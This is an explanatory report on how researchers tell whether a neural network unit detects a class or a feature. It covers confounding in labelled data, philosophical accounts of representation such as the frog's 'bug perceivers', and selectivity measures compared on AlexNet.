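# Class selectivity and feature detection: how to tell what a neural network unit responds to

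## Units, classes and features: the background

Class selectivity is the degree to which part of a neural network responds more strongly to inputs from one category than to inputs from all the others. Feature detection is a response to a property of the input, such as fur or a wheel, whatever the input's category. The two are easy to confuse. Suppose part of an image-recognition network responds strongly to photographs of five dog breeds and hardly at all to anything else. It may be responding to the breeds themselves or to a kind of fur they share, and even a large set of labelled photographs can fit both descriptions equally well.

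Researchers call these parts units. A unit is either a hidden neuron, which lies between the network's input and output, or a channel of a convolutional layer, a type of layer explained below. For each input, a unit produces an activation, which is one number for a neuron and a grid of numbers for a channel.

### From image to activation

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. Successive layers of units then transform these numbers. A unit in a fully connected layer takes the activation of every unit in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the network's outputs match the labels as well as possible. The unit then applies an activation function to its sum. In convolutional networks this is usually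 the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

For example, a unit with three inputs might have weights of 0.5, 3 and −2, and a bias of 0.3. If the inputs are 2, 0 and 1, the sum is −0.7 and the activation is 0. If the third input drops to 0, the sum and the activation both rise to 1.3.

A convolutional layer does the same arithmetic but keeps track of position. Each channel has a small block of weights, called a filter, and applies that one filter all over the image. Shi and Chu (2017), in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units*, write the activation of channel k at row i and column j as

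Z(k, i, j) = max(0, Σ W(k, c, r, s) · I(c, i + r, j + s))

where I is the layer's input, W holds the weights, and the sum runs over the input's channels c and over the rows r and columns s of the filter. The weights do not depend on i or j. A channel that responds to a wheel in the bottom left corner therefore responds to the same wheel in the top right, and its activations form a map of where the pattern occurs. Researchers who need one number per image usually take the largest value in the map, or the average.

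One example is AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest of 2012. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how an input of 224 by 224 pixels goes first to 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, which the network applies at every fourth pixel. Four more convolutional layers follow, the last with 256 channels. After some of these layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Then come two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each, and a final layer with one unit for each of the 1,000 classes that AlexNet can assign. Each final unit stands for a class because training pushes it towards a high value for that class and a low value for the rest. Training does not assign classes to units in the earlier layers in this way, so this report focuses on what those hidden units respond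 to.

ReLU also explains why so many activations are zero. Shi and Chu recorded the activations of AlexNet and two other networks during training and found that between about 50% and 95% were exactly zero, depending on the layer, with many layers above 70%. A zero shows that the sum was not positive but not how far below zero it fell, so a picture that narrowly fails to activate a unit produces the same zero as one with nothing relevant in it.

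Many newer networks use smoother functions. One, GELU, multiplies the sum x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, which turns most negative sums into small negative numbers. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that in MaxViT-Tiny, an image network that uses GELU, 70.5% of the sums were negative but only 1.5% of the activations were zero. After one further round of training with ReLU, 74% of the activations were zero. Most language models also use smoother functions, and according to *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), they typically have no strictly zero activations. Calling a unit in such a model "off" therefore requires choosing a threshold.

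### ImageNet and its classes

Much of the work on selective units uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the version that became standard, which has 1,000 classes. A class is a label that the network learns to assign, such as "monarch butterfly". The training set has about 1.28 million images, with between 732 and 1,300 for each class. The organisers found candidate pictures by typing class names into search engines, and paid people online to confirm that each picture showed the class. They gave every picture one label. They also chose the classes so that none contains another. For example, "dog" is not a class because 120 breeds of dog are.

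A network that has to distinguish 120 dog breeds can benefit from units that respond to dogs in general, to particular groups of breeds, or to ears, snouts or coats. A unit with high activations for five breeds could be any of these kinds.

### Three readings of one unit

Under the class hypothesis, such a unit responds to inputs because they belong to certain classes, whatever they look like. Under the feature hypothesis, it responds to a property that those classes share, wherever that property appears. A feature here is any property of an input that can vary independently of its label, such as fur, a collar, a colour or an outdoor setting. In *Zoom In*, an essay on interpreting the inner workings of vision networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) remark that people often lack the words to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from "an object detector".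 They attribute part of the field's disagreement about meaningful units to this lack of vocabulary.

A third possibility is that no single description fits. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in InceptionV1, another ImageNet network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, the results contained recognisable whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They call such a unit polysemantic. The usual explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has units, so some units have to represent several.

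Polysemantic units are common. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, start by observing that most neurons in today's large models are hard to interpret. They picked out neurons whose activations closely track those of a neuron in a separately trained model. The number of these shared neurons grew with model size, but only as the total neuron count raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7, so doubling the neurons multiplied the shared ones by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. In vision models, they then gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most and asked whether the images reflected one coherent visual feature. As models grew, GPT-5.4 said yes more often for the shared neurons and less often for the rest. Dravid and colleagues treat this judgment as a proxy, but it is of limited use for telling what a neuron responds to,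 since 20 pictures of furry dogs would look coherent whether the neuron responded to the dogs or to the fur.

### Items, classes and features

Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, uses a small imaginary network to distinguish three kinds of selectivity. The network sorts 30 pictures, ten each of cats, dogs and mice. One unit has a high activation for a single picture of a cat and almost none for the other 29. Martin calls this item selectivity. The unit has low class selectivity because it barely responds to the other nine cats. A second unit has class selectivity, with high activations for all ten cats and low ones for every dog and mouse. A third unit has high activations for some of the cats, some of the dogs and no mice, because it is active exactly when a collar is visible. This is feature selectivity, and sorting the pictures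 into cats, dogs and mice would not reveal it, because "collar" is not one of the labels.

Classes form a closed list. In Martin's example they are exclusive, since a picture labelled "cat" cannot also be labelled "dog", and exhaustive, since the three labels cover all 30 pictures. A researcher can therefore measure a unit's selectivity for every class. If all the results are low, the unit is not class-selective on those data. It also makes sense to average class selectivity over all the units of a network and compare the result with another network's average.

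Unlike classes, features cannot be listed in full, and one picture can have many of them at once. Besides collars and settings, a researcher could add brightness, pose, fluffiness and endless others. If a unit has low selectivity for every feature on the list, that rules out only those features. The unit might also respond to a combination, for example by being active only when the animal is outdoors and its collar is visible, and just 20 yes-or-no features give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Features also have no fixed level of detail. Martin asks whether, in a collection of clothing pictures, "sleeves" should be one feature or whether long and short sleeves are two. Some features would not occur to anyone beforehand. Olah and colleagues were at first puzzled by units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth surface on the other, though they later thought they had no reason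 to be. Such a contrast often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background.

Classes look tidy partly because of how images are labelled. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are kept out of training and used to check a network. They found that 33.3% show objects from more than one class, that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, and that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five errors in the 1,500 test images they checked. The gap is probably due largely to how closely each team looked. For example, a picture labelled as one desert viper turned out to show another species, which non-experts can barely tell apart from it. For anyone studying units, the images with several objects are the bigger problem. One image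 labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If a keyboard unit is active for it, that is counted as a response to the wrong class.

### Held-out and out-of-distribution inputs

A unit's selectivity is always relative to a set of inputs, and may differ on another set. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) addresses the standard worry that a cell which has responded to only one class so far might also respond to an untested input. The researchers used a task small enough that they could present every possible input. This is impossible with photographs, and the paper concedes that experimenters and reviewers then have to decide what counts as a reasonable set of inputs.

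Held-out inputs differ from out-of-distribution inputs. A held-out input is one that researchers kept out of training, or out of the data they used to work out what a unit responds to. ImageNet's validation and test images are held out, but they come from the same search engines as the training images and resemble them closely. Researchers can also hold out a whole class, such as one breed of dog, and see how a unit responds to it. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as a pencil sketch, or a cat with the skin of an elephant. Several public test sets contain out-of-distribution images of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, ImageNet-R of paintings, toys and other renditions, and ObjectNet of household objects in unusual positions and places. ImageNetV2 instead closely follows the original method of collecting photographs,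 and Volkov and colleagues find that it has the same problems as the original.

### Where the question comes from

Neuroscientists argued about selective cells long before anyone could inspect a large artificial network. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the phrase "grandmother cell" to a lecture that Jerome Lettvin gave at MIT in 1969. Lettvin joked about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that hold a patient's memory of his mother, and then moves on to grandmothers. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had proposed a similar idea in earnest, which he called gnostic units. Barwich objects that the idea never became precise. It remained unclear whether such a cell should respond to one particular grandmother or to grandmothers generally, and which features it would pick up. Recordings from real neurons later provided evidence for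 the debate.

Psychologists distinguish between localist codes, in which each thing has its own unit, and distributed codes, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern across many units and each unit helps represent many things. Martin takes these definitions from a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who had trained a network to map the spellings of 20 words to their meanings and found that removing any one hidden unit caused errors on several words. Martin cautions that the definitions describe whole layers, and that some units in a distributed code may still respond to very few things. A highly selective unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit is dedicated to one class.

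Machine learning researchers have favoured the term "object detector". Bolei Zhou and colleagues applied it in 2015 to highly selective units in networks trained on objects and scenes. Gale and colleagues later disputed the term, arguing that such units miss many members of their class or respond to many things outside it.

### What depends on the answer

The readings lead to different predictions about inputs that nobody has tried yet. Imagine a unit that is active for nearly every breed of dog in ImageNet:

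| New input | If the unit responds to dogs | If the unit responds to fur |
|---|---|---|
| A hairless dog | active | inactive |
| A line drawing of a terrier | active | inactive |
| A brown bear | inactive | active |
| A sheepskin rug | inactive | active |

When later layers use this unit's activation as evidence for "dog", a unit that detects fur will tend to make the network mistake rugs for dogs and miss shaved dogs, while a unit that detects dogs will not. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs would hardly reveal the difference, because the dogs in them have fur about as often as the dogs in the training set. The size of the errors also depends on the thousands of other units, some of which may respond to snouts or ears and compensate for this one's mistakes.

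## Why labelled data may not decide, and what "detecting" means

A set of labelled photographs can separate the class hypothesis from the feature hypothesis only if some of the photographs show the class without the feature, or the feature without the class. Many sets contain few of either. Statisticians call this problem confounding, where two possible causes vary together and it is hard to tell which one produces an effect. If every photograph of a tank in a collection had a blue sky, and no other photograph did, the collection could not show whether a network had learned to recognise tanks or blue skies.

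### The confounding argument

Suppose a unit prefers five furry classes. Let C(x) = 1 if image x belongs to one of the five and 0 otherwise, and let F(x) = 1 if the image shows fur and 0 otherwise. The unit fires when its activation exceeds some threshold. Under the class hypothesis, it fires with probability p when C(x) = 1 and q when C(x) = 0. Under the feature hypothesis, it fires with probability p when F(x) = 1 and q when F(x) = 0.

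Suppose that every image of the five classes shows fur and no other image does. Then C(x) = F(x) throughout the sample, and each image is equally likely to make the unit fire under both hypotheses. The ratio of the probabilities of the full results under the two hypotheses is therefore exactly 1, and a million more images of the same kind wouldn't change it. Selectivity scores don't help, because researchers calculate them from the same activations and labels. The same argument applies to exact levels of activation.

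Real collections usually contain some exceptions. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so five classes supply up to 6,500. If 1% of these show an animal with no visible fur, perhaps because it has been clipped, only 65 images show the class without the feature. ImageNet's labels record breeds, not fur, so someone has to find these images. Wrong labels make this harder. If 2% of the 6,500 labels were wrong, the 130 mislabelled images would outnumber the informative ones two to one.

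The amount of fur can also provide evidence. A fur unit should respond more to a long-haired animal than to a short-haired one of the same class, while a unit that responds only to class membership should not. But this test requires measuring the fur, and long-haired animals may differ in other ways too, for example by filling more of the picture. Fur is also confounded with other features, since the animals in all five classes probably have ears and four legs and tend to be photographed on lawns. Evidence against the class hypothesis therefore does not by itself favour fur over these other features.

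### Predictions for four kinds of input

Two yes-or-no properties give four kinds of input. The table shows how often a unit would fire on each kind under five hypotheses, with made-up rates of 90% for inputs the unit prefers and 2% for the rest.

| The unit responds to | Class with feature (a furry dog of a preferred breed) | Class without feature (the same dog, clipped) | Feature without class (an unfamiliar furry animal) | Neither (a teapot) |
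|---|---|---|---|---|
| the class, strictly | 90% | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| the class, with spillover | 90% | 90% | 40% | 2% |
| the feature | 90% | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| the two together only | 90% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| either one | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2% |

A confounded sample contains only furry members of the preferred classes and furless members of other classes, and for those inputs all five rows agree. "With spillover" means that the unit is a class detector that also responds, less reliably, to things that look like its class. This is realistic because training never corrects a unit's response to an animal missing from the training set. The rates for clipped dogs are idealised, since clipping also changes a dog's outline and exposes its skin, so even a good class detector might fire at fewer than 90% of them.

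### A worked example

Suppose that a unit fires on 90% of the images from its five furry classes and on 2% of the rest. A researcher shows it 20 images of an unfamiliar furry animal, and it fires on 14 of them. If each image independently has a probability r of making the unit fire, the probability of this result is

P(14 of 20) = 38,760 × r¹⁴ × (1 − r)⁶

where 38,760 is the number of ways to choose 14 images out of 20. The feature hypothesis sets r at 0.9, the strict class hypothesis at 0.02, and the spillover hypothesis at 0.4. The 38,760 cancels out in a comparison between any two of them:

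feature against strict class: (0.9 / 0.02)¹⁴ × (0.1 / 0.98)⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁷

feature against class with spillover: (0.9 / 0.4)¹⁴ × (0.1 / 0.6)⁶ ≈ 1.8

The result favours the feature hypothesis over a strict class detector by about 10¹⁷ to 1, but over a class detector with spillover by only about 1.8 to 1. The first ratio is too high, because 20 photographs of one species are too alike to count as 20 independent tests. The second compares two hypotheses that both fit the result poorly. A fur detector should have fired about 18 times and a class detector with spillover about 8 times, and each had less than a 1% chance of firing exactly 14 times, as the unit did.

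The comparison depends heavily on the spillover rate of 0.4. Someone who chose the rate after seeing the result could choose 0.7 instead, and the class hypothesis would then fit about 22 times better than the feature hypothesis. A supporter of the feature hypothesis could also adjust it afterwards, by deciding that this animal's fur is rather short. A researcher must therefore state both hypotheses, with their rates, before running the test. With 0.9 and 0.4 fixed in advance, each additional response would multiply the odds in favour of the feature hypothesis by 13.5, and 18 responses would favour it by about 60,000 to 1.

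Clipped animals from the five classes would make a better test, because the spillover rate doesn't affect the prediction. Both kinds of class detector should fire at about 90% of them and a fur detector at about 2%. If the unit fired at 14 clipped animals out of 20, the odds would again be 10¹⁷ to 1, but in favour of a class detector.

### The frog's "bug perceivers"

Suppose that tests like these succeed and show that the unit fires at bears and sheepskin rugs but not at clipped dogs. One could say that it detects fur, or that it detects dogs and makes mistakes. Neuroscientists faced the same choice when studying frogs.

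In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single optic nerve fibres while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres, the "convexity detectors", responded when a small dark object moved into view and kept responding if it stopped there. They did not respond to changes in general lighting and barely responded to objects lighter than the background. They responded well to a dark square 8 degrees wide when it moved in corner first, but not at all when it moved in edge first.

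The researchers also took a large colour photograph of grass and flowers, from a frog's point of view, and waved it in front of the eye. The fibres did not respond. They responded very well when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality that excited it most, and took the fibre to measure how much of that quality a stimulus has. By this rule, the convexity detectors measure something like small, dark roundness in motion against a background. But Lettvin and colleagues were also tempted to call them "bug perceivers", and asked whether one could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug". The frog's behaviour fits either name. The frog leaps at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one,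 including dangled meat, and it will starve among food that stays still.

In a pond, flies and small dark moving things are heavily confounded. A black disc on a magnet separates them, and the fibres' response to it shows that they do not need a fly to respond. This does not settle whether that response is a mistake, and neither would more recordings from the same fibres.

### The disjunction problem

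Philosophers of mind ask more generally what makes an internal state about one thing and not another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises this question for artificial networks, asking what makes a representation about cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things".

The simplest answer is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. By this answer, her belief represents "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is right. Whatever causes an apparent mistake becomes part of the content, so mistakes are impossible. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". The frog's fibre would represent "fly or pellet or disc", and the unit in the example would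 represent "dog or bear or rug". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation, including one for machine learning, has to deal with this problem.

**Informational accounts** start from correlation. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain, given the state and normal background circumstances. In a pond where the flies are exactly the small, dark, moving things, the frog's fibre indicates both a fly and a small, dark, moving thing. Once some of those things are pellets, it indicates only a small, dark, moving thing. Network units rarely meet this standard. If the unit in the worked example belonged to a network with 1,000 equally common classes, only about 18% of the images that made it fire would come from its five classes.

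Machine learning researchers usually accept something weaker. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, describes a common usage in which a state represents anything it statistically depends on. The review points out that a single state then represents many things at once. For example, a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and an element of some texture. Class selectivity is a dependence of this kind, so a unit with a very high score for dogs may also represent fur.

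On **causal accounts**, what a state represents depends on which of its causes matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes Fodor's way of identifying that cause, called asymmetric dependence. Foxes sometimes cause thoughts of dogs, but only because dogs cause them. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still cause them if foxes did not. The thoughts are therefore about dogs. The same reasoning suggests that the frog's fibre represents small, dark, moving things rather than flies. If such things no longer excited the fibre, flies would not either, but if flies turned white and stopped exciting it, pellets still would.

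**Functional accounts**, also called teleological accounts, explain what a state represents by what the state is for. A column of mercury responds to air pressure as well as to temperature, but in a thermometer its function is to indicate temperature. In animals, functions usually come from natural selection. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, then found a difficulty with this. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down into sediment with little oxygen, which they need to survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. This is an error if the tiny magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured indicating both, since the bacteria found the low oxygen by following the field.

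Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander reach opposite conclusions about such cases. Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. The frog's tongue-striking system helped its ancestors survive only when the signal coincided with food, so for her the signal means "frog food", and a response to a pellet is an error. Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Natural selection can only have favoured sensitivities that the visual system had, and the frog's eye cannot sense nutritional value. On her account, the signal therefore means "something small, dark and moving", and a response to a pellet is correct. Her account still allows for errors, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs, which are neither small nor prey-like.

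Other philosophers have proposed that the content of the frog's prey signal is "small, dark, moving food" or simply "fly", and Daniel Dennett sees no harm in leaving it indeterminate. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that no existing account solves the problem, and offers another functional account. According to Baker and colleagues, the signal's content is still in dispute.

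### What the accounts imply for a fur unit

The table applies these accounts to a unit in a network trained to name breeds. The unit fires at all kinds of furry things but not at clipped dogs.

| Account | What the unit detects | Is firing at a sheepskin rug a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict indication (Dretske) | fur, if nothing else ever activates it | no, since a state cannot indicate something false |
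| Statistical dependence | fur, dogs and anything else that goes with them | no |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | fur | no |
| Function to indicate (Dretske) | fur or dogs | undecided |
| Function for the user (Millikan) | the preferred breeds | yes |
| Function to respond (Neander) | fur | no |

On Millikan's account, the users of the unit's activation are the later layers, which training adjusted to produce the right breed name. The activation helps them do this only when the picture shows one of the preferred breeds. On Neander's account, training can only have favoured a sensitivity the unit had, and this unit is sensitive to fur.

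Both answers assume that training can give a unit a function. Several philosophers allow functions to come from learning, but Fodor objected to deriving content from a learning period. One of his objections, that learning has no clear end, hardly applies to a network whose weights stay fixed after training. His other objection applies well to networks. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs, finishes the training and then mistakes a fox for a dog. The same fox would have fooled the student just before the training ended, so the student may as well have learned "dog or fox". Similarly, a rug would have activated the fur unit during training. The teacher's intention might settle that the student learned "dog". The nearest equivalent in a network is the labels, which specify what the output units are for but not what the hidden units are for.

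The reasoning that favours fur over dogs also favours the pixel pattern over fur, because fur reaches the network only as a pattern of pixels. If artificial fur looked exactly like real fur in photographs, neither one's ability to activate the unit would depend on the other's, so on Fodor's account the unit would detect neither. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, say that avoiding both unwanted lists and unwanted intermediate causes is "the hard problem" for theories that rely purely on probabilities. Anyone studying an image network can largely avoid the issue by saying that the unit detects "fur-like texture".

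Millikan and Neander agree about which inputs make the unit fire but disagree about which of those responses are errors, so choosing between them makes no difference to predicting activations. It does matter for the word "detector". Martin notes that in psychology and neuroscience a detector is a single cell that represents a significant event and triggers a response. The word also implies some accuracy, since we expect a bus detector to fire strongly for buses and weakly for everything else. The same activations could make a unit a poor bus detector and an excellent wheel detector, so someone has to choose the target before counting false alarms. Baker and colleagues give the example of a face-responsive brain area that reacts to electrical outlets that look like faces. The reaction counts as an error if the area's task is to identify people, which is the researcher's assumption.

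Evidence about how the network uses a unit could support one choice of target. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the common approach of altering a unit's activity to see what else changes, but adds that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies". Silencing a fur unit might make the network worse at recognising dogs, but so might silencing a dog unit. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) is more sceptical, and argues that a unit's meaning remains "highly under-determined" even when its activation correlates with a definite feature. Even if that is right about meaning, researchers can still test whether the unit fires at clipped dogs.

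### Is a class just an abstract feature?

One could reply that the two hypotheses differ only in degree. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues measured the class selectivity of units in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They wrote that a class can be viewed as "a highly abstract feature", and suggested that their results might therefore extend to features, which they did not examine.

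Much of this reply is right. An image network receives only pixels, so no hidden unit can respond to class membership regardless of what the members look like. At most, it can respond to very different-looking members, such as furry dogs, clipped dogs and drawings of dogs, while staying inactive for non-members that resemble them. The more varied the members that activate it, the better the class hypothesis describes it, and there is no obvious point at which a feature detector becomes a class detector.

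The boundary also depends on the list of labels. Martin's collar unit has feature selectivity only because the labels are "cat", "dog" and "mouse". If someone relabelled the same pictures "collar" and "no collar", the unit would have class selectivity without any change to its weights.

Martin points out that class membership is all or nothing, and that training treats every member of a class as an equally good example, whereas many features come in degrees. Martin imagines a unit that activates strongly for pictures of faces, more strongly for close-ups or several faces, and moderately for drawings of faces and other round objects. "Face-ness" might describe such a unit better than "face". Graded responses are some evidence for a feature, but a class detector with spillover could also produce them.

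The reply is harder to defend for arbitrary classes. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, so the images in a class had nothing in particular in common. Networks can still learn such labels by memorising the images. A unit that preferred one shuffled class would have no shared feature to detect, and the best description of it might be just a list of pictures. For ordinary classes, though, shared features seem to matter a lot. Martin found higher class selectivity in networks that learned classes of similar items than in networks that learned arbitrary ones.

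Even if classes are abstract features, results about class selectivity do not automatically extend to other features. Morcos and colleagues measure class selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes. If half the cats, half the dogs and half the mice wore collars, a perfect collar unit would have the same average for every class, so its class selectivity would be zero. The four-way comparison works whether or not classes are abstract features, because it needs only two properties that can occur separately. For example, a clipped dog is a dog without fur.

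## Scores computed from activations on labelled images

Every ImageNet picture has a class label, but most features, such as fur, are not labelled, so many researchers use classes instead. They record a unit's activation for each image, group the activations by class, and calculate a single score for how strongly the unit prefers one class. These scores directly test the hypothesis that a unit detects a class, but the formulas differ so much that the same unit can get a perfect score on one and almost zero on another.

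### Comparing averages

If μ₁ is a unit's average activation for its top class and μ₂ is the mean of its averages for all the other classes, the measure that Morcos and colleagues use is

class selectivity index = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

For a convolutional channel, the class selectivity index uses activations averaged over the whole map. The index is 0 if the unit has the same average activation for every class and 1 if only one class activates it. A score of 0.5 means the top class activates the unit three times as strongly as the other classes do on average.

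On ImageNet, μ₂ is an average over 999 classes, so strong responses to a few of them barely change it. Suppose a unit responds equally to k classes out of N and not at all to the rest. Then μ₂ = μ₁ × (k − 1) / (N − 1), and the formula simplifies to

index = (N − k) / (N + k − 2)

A unit that responds equally to 5 of 1,000 classes, and not at all to the rest, has a class selectivity index of about 0.99 (995/1,003), so it looks like a detector of one class. With 5 of 10 classes, the index is about 0.38 (5/13). A unit that responds equally to 53 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes still scores 0.90, and one that responds equally to all 120 dog breeds scores 0.79. Weak background activity lowers the index far more than a few extra classes do. If a unit responds to every other class at a tenth of full strength, it scores 0.82 with one preferred class and 0.81 with five.

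The index also doesn't measure how many images in the top class activate the unit. If a unit is active for only one image, μ₂ is zero and the index is 1.0. Martin found a unit like this in a network trained on handwritten digits. In Martin's sample of 9,547 units from 78 small networks, 11% had zero activation for 99% of the images.

Another limitation, noted by Morcos and colleagues, is that a unit carrying a little information about every class gets a low index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class, and got similar results.

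### Looking at the top images

Another approach ignores most of the images. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues took the 60 images that activated each unit most, and asked people what the images had in common and how many of them showed it. They called a unit a detector if more than 75% did. Gale and colleagues use class labels instead of human raters:

precision = (number of the top 60 images that belong to the class) / 60

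The reported class is the one with the highest precision. Using labels instead of raters limits the answer to the names of classes, whereas a rater can name a feature such as "wheels". Precision is also computed from only sixty images, less than 5% of a class with 1,300, so a unit with perfect precision might still be inactive for most of its class.

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, count how many classes appear among the top images. They take a unit's top N images and weight each by its activation. M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight. Then

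index = (N − M) / (N − 1)

The index is 1 if all the images come from one class and 0 if each comes from a different one. Their experiments use N = 100 and a share of 100%, so M is the number of classes among the top 100 images. A unit with 20 images from each of five classes scores 0.96, but so does a unit with 96 images from one class and one from each of four others. Lowering the share to 90% would separate them, because M would fall to 1 for the second unit and stay at 5 for the first.

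Rafegas and colleagues applied the index to VGG-M, an ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. In the third layer, about 5% of the units were quite class-selective. In the fifth, more than half scored above 0.6, which means that each unit's top 100 images came from fewer than about 40 classes. For 20% of the units in that layer, they came from fewer than 20. A random set of 100 images would come from about 95 classes. These units are clearly selective for something, but a unit that responds to 20 or 40 classes could easily be detecting a part or texture that those classes share.

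### Stricter measures

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues developed a much stricter test, localist selectivity, to look for "grandmother cells" in small recurrent networks, which process sequences. A unit passes only if every image of the class activates it more than any image outside the class. Martin expresses this as a number:

localist selectivity = (lowest activation inside the class) − (highest activation outside it), or 0 if this is negative

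About 70% of Martin's 9,547 units scored zero, so Gale and colleagues add a more gradual measure, recall at perfect precision. This is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than every image outside the class does. Both measures depend on the one image outside the class that activates the unit most, which is risky because an ImageNet label can omit something in the photograph. If a photograph labelled "daisy" has a monarch butterfly on the flower, a perfect monarch unit would respond strongly to it and lose most of its score. Gale and colleagues also calculate recall at 95% precision, which tolerates a few such images.

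Maximum informedness uses all the images. For any threshold t, recall is the share of the class's images above t, and the false alarm rate is the share of all other images above t. The measure is the largest difference between them:

maximum informedness = max over t of [recall(t) − false alarm rate(t)]

On this measure, a useless unit scores about 0 and a perfect unit scores 1. Martin's digit unit, which is active for one of the roughly 1,100 images in its class, scores 0.0009. Martin compared the measure with precision, localist selectivity and the class selectivity index, and judged it the most reliable of the four.

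The table shows how six measures would score four invented units on 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each. None of the units responds to anything else.

| Measure | Responds to one class | Responds to five classes equally | Responds to five classes, one of them 10% more strongly | Responds to a single image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Precision, top 60 (active images only) | 1.0 | about 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
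| Rafegas index, top 100 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Localist selectivity (activations scaled to 0–1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| Maximum informedness | 1.0 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

Maximum informedness avoids the inflated score for the single image, but it is as insensitive to four extra classes as the class selectivity index, because both treat four classes as a tiny part of the other 999. The third unit has only a small preference for one class but gets a perfect score on four of the measures, because they depend mainly on the order of the activations and not on the gaps between them. Only localist selectivity shows how small the preference is.

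Researchers usually apply these measures only to high activations. One of Martin's units, in a network trained on pictures of clothing, had zero activation for every image of one class and maximum activation for every image of the other nine. The unit separates that class perfectly, but with the usual formulas its index was 0.07 and its maximum informedness was 0.13.

Another unit from the clothing networks had its highest class selectivity index for class 5 (sandals, in the dataset's standard numbering), its highest precision for class 8 (bags) and its highest informedness for class 9 (ankle boots). A researcher using only one of these measures would have named one class and might not have looked for a feature that shoes and bags share.

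### The AlexNet comparison

Gale and colleagues applied most of these measures to the same units in AlexNet. They ran the network on all of the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training images and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded activations from the last three hidden layers: 233 of the 256 channels in the final convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer (fc6), and 2,239 of the 4,096 units in the second (fc7). This probably raised the scores, because AlexNet had trained on these images and they left out the ones it misclassified.

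The measures disagreed sharply. In fc7, 1,487 units (two thirds of those tested) had a class selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers passed the localist test. Unit 255 in fc7, which responded most strongly to monarch butterflies, had the highest recall at perfect precision, at 0.08. Its precision was 0.97 and its class selectivity index was 0.9, yet at least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

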